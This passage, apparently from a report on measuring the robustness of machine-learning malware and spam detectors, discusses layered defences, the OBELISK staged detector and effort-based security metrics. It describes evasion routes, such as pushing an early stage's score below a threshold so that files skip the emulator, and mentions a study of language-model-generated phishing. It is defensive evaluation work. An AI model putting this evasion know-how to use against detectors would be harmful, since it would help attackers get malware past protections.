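Battista Biggio, who took part in the exchange with Berlin, defended laboratory tests because they show that some designs, such as networks that learn from raw bytes, are much less secure than others. He said the tests were never meant to show that an attack would get past a complete antivirus product. *EXE-Bench* later showed that MalConv is one of the less secure designs. Apruzzese and colleagues think Biggio and Berlin were both right but had different attackers in mind. Vendors worry about campaigns that reach thousands of victims, whereas most research papers describe a careful attack on one target.

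A worst-case test can't show which weaknesses attackers will use, however. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes one study in which attackers had exploited at most 35% of known software vulnerabilities, and another in which 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of attacks. If classifiers are similar, a vendor who fixes weaknesses in order of attack success rate may spend a lot of effort on ones nobody would have used. It makes sense to find weaknesses with worst-case tests and use evidence from incidents to decide which to fix first.

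### The classifier as one part of a product

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them inside larger pipelines. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour such as posting very fast. Only the last layer examines the content of a post, which is the task most research papers attack.

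A spammer whose post disappears doesn't learn which layer of the system caught it. The system may also respond late, or require the user to solve a puzzle instead of deleting the post. An attack that needs 500 quick queries could fail at the first layer, and the attacker would learn nothing about the content classifier.

Two measures in Pendleton and colleagues' survey help with products like this. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the sets of attacks that each tool detects, then

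- collective detection power = attacks in X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … / all attacks
- relative detection power of a new tool = attacks that only the new tool detects / all attacks

Suppose a classifier catches 60 of 100 altered files and a behaviour monitor catches 50. Together they catch between 60 and 100. They would catch 80 if their misses were independent, but there is no reason to expect that, because an attack may disguise both the file and its behaviour or make one of them more conspicuous. The evaluator therefore has to run the same altered files through both tools to find the combined figure. Using both can also increase false alarms. If each tool wrongly flags 1% of legitimate files, the two together may flag up to 2%.

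This calculation assumes that every tool examines every file and that any one of them can block it. To save time, some products let an early stage clear a file, which creates a shortcut for the attacker. Ponte and colleagues measured the effect with OBELISK, a Windows detector they built to resemble commercial products. It has three stages:

1. 236 signature rules for known malware, together with a list of 2,648 known Windows files
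2. boosted trees that use the EMBER features
3. a neural network, Nebula, that reads a report of what the program does in an emulator, which imitates Windows

In the standard version, every file that the first two stages neither recognise nor flag goes to the emulator. In the faster versions, the second stage clears a file if its trees give a malware probability of δ or less, and blocks it if they give 1 − δ or more. Only the files in between go to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, with each of three ways of training the stages. Including the standard version, they tested 37 systems, all set to a false positive rate of about 1%.

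The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others, because legitimate files had to pass through every stage. The version that was fastest to train used the largest δ and trained Nebula on 3,373 reports instead of 67,611. It still detected about 96% of malware, so training on fewer reports seemed to do very little harm to performance on clean files.

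Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious files by adding content, with at most 500 queries per file for each attack method, and counted a file as evading detection if any method worked. Under attack, however, the standard version was the most robust against nearly every kind of attacker, and the versions trained on filtered data were the least robust. With a moderate δ, the best of the filtered versions detected fewer attacks than the standard version, but by less than 10% on average. With the largest δ, an attacker could evade detection by pushing the trees' probability below 3.7%, since the file would then never reach the emulator. The last stage of that version also stopped almost none of the altered files that reached it.

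Signatures correctly classified only about 13% of the normal test files. But in the standard version, the signature stage stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know the rules and about 25% when the attacker did. Vendors often store signatures on customers' computers, where a determined attacker may be able to extract them, so the lower figure is safer for planning.

All these robustness figures are upper limits. Ponte and colleagues developed the attacks against the first stages or a stand-in, then tested them on the full system. An attacker who queried the full system could do better. Ponte and colleagues also left out files that the software failed to process, which a real product must handle somehow. The ranking of the versions is probably more reliable than the percentages. Their recommendation of the standard version as the most accurate is harder to accept, because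 they also found that detection falls when more files go to the emulator.

The attacks also take up the defender's time, because altered files that pass the first two stages go to the emulator, which takes about eight seconds per file. An attacker might be able to overload the product this way without evading it, a possibility Ponte and colleagues plan to study.

Human analysts are the least tested part of the defense. The phishing detector referred thousands of uncertain pages to them in a month, and their decisions helped improve it. An evasive file that works once may therefore stop working when the attacker sends it to many people. A test that runs each altered file once can't measure this effect, which may determine whether a campaign makes money.

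### Effort in days and money

General computer security has measures that come closer to what an attacker spends. One is penetration resistance, the working days or money that a hired team of attackers (a red team) needs to break into a system. An evaluator could apply it to a classifier by giving several teams the same malicious files and detector, then recording the hours each team spends. Pendleton and colleagues warn that the result depends on the team, so a single team's time may reflect its skill or luck.

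Another measure, effort to security failure, is the effort an attacker needs to get from their initial access rights to the ones they want. It suits products with several layers because the evaluator can add up the effort of getting past each one. But it requires a list of possible routes, which will omit any that nobody knows about.

Time to first compromise looks easier to measure because it uses records from real computers. It runs from when a computer enters service to its first malware alarm. One study that Pendleton and colleagues describe used 5.6 million alarms from about 262,000 computers. The times followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large values can dominate the average, so the median is more informative. This measure is dangerous for judging a detector, though, because malware that evades detection causes no alarm, so a detector that missed all malware would appear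 to prevent every compromise.

The computing resources an attack needs are easier to observe. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University (Meyers, 2025), compares the resources that attacks and defences need, mostly for image classifiers. Meyers finds that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, or time proportional to the size of the task, which gives them an advantage over defenders. The thesis also introduces the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, a metric that predicts whether a model will fail under attack, so that developers can reject weak designs early. A later part extends the metric to real-world cost and finds that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to malware, because attackers must keep a modified program working, which changing pixels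 doesn't require.

| Measure | Inputs | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration resistance | Several teams, a fixed target, hours and wages | Differences in skill between teams |
| Effort to security failure | Possible routes and the effort of each step | Unknown routes and guessed effort |
| Time to first compromise | Dated alarms from many computers | Attacks that cause no alarm |
| Computing cost | Running times and hardware prices | Choice of attack, and human work left out |
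| Break-even accuracy | Share of attacks, error costs, accuracy loss and training cost | Attack share and error costs may be wrong by a factor of ten |

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating human effort from the time people took to write an attack's code, using the dated changes in its repository. They call this imperfect. It leaves out the years the programmer spent learning how Windows files work, and a second attacker who downloads the finished code needs almost no effort. An evaluator should therefore give two figures, one for developing an attack and one for reusing it.

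### What cheaper labour does to older estimates

Estimates based on working days go out of date when software takes over the work. Phishing Tackle, a security company, describes a university study in which an automated pipeline built on language models researched people from their email addresses and wrote each of them a personal phishing message. The researchers sent messages to 7,700 people. Personalised messages cost about three US cents each and received nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones. The study shows that software can now do work that once took a person's time for every victim, but it doesn't show whether the messages would get past a spam filter.

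Cheaper labour affects the measures of resilience differently. A certificate is unaffected, because it holds regardless of what an attempt costs. The minimum number of changed features or bytes stays the same, but it may represent much less work. Waiting times may hardly change, because a phishing site still needs weeks to reach the age and traffic of an established one, and a limit on queries per account applies to software as much as to people.

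Experts' estimates of the effort each change takes are the most likely to go out of date as attackers' tools improve. Detector A was harder to evade than detector B because rewriting part of a program took 10 units of effort and deleting four pieces of text took 4. If AI agents cut the effort of rewriting to 3 units and deleting the text still takes 4, A becomes easier to evade than B, even though neither detector has changed and each evasion still changes the same number of features as before.

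An evaluator can keep an estimate usable by recording human hours, computing and queries separately. Suppose an attack took 12 working days at $500 a day and $50 of computing, a total of $6,050. If an AI agent later does 90% of the human work for another $100 of computing, the cost falls to $750. The original total would then be about eight times too high, and readers who had only that total couldn't correct it. The evaluator could measure the actual saving by repeating the test with and without an AI agent, using the same files and detector and checking that the altered files still work.
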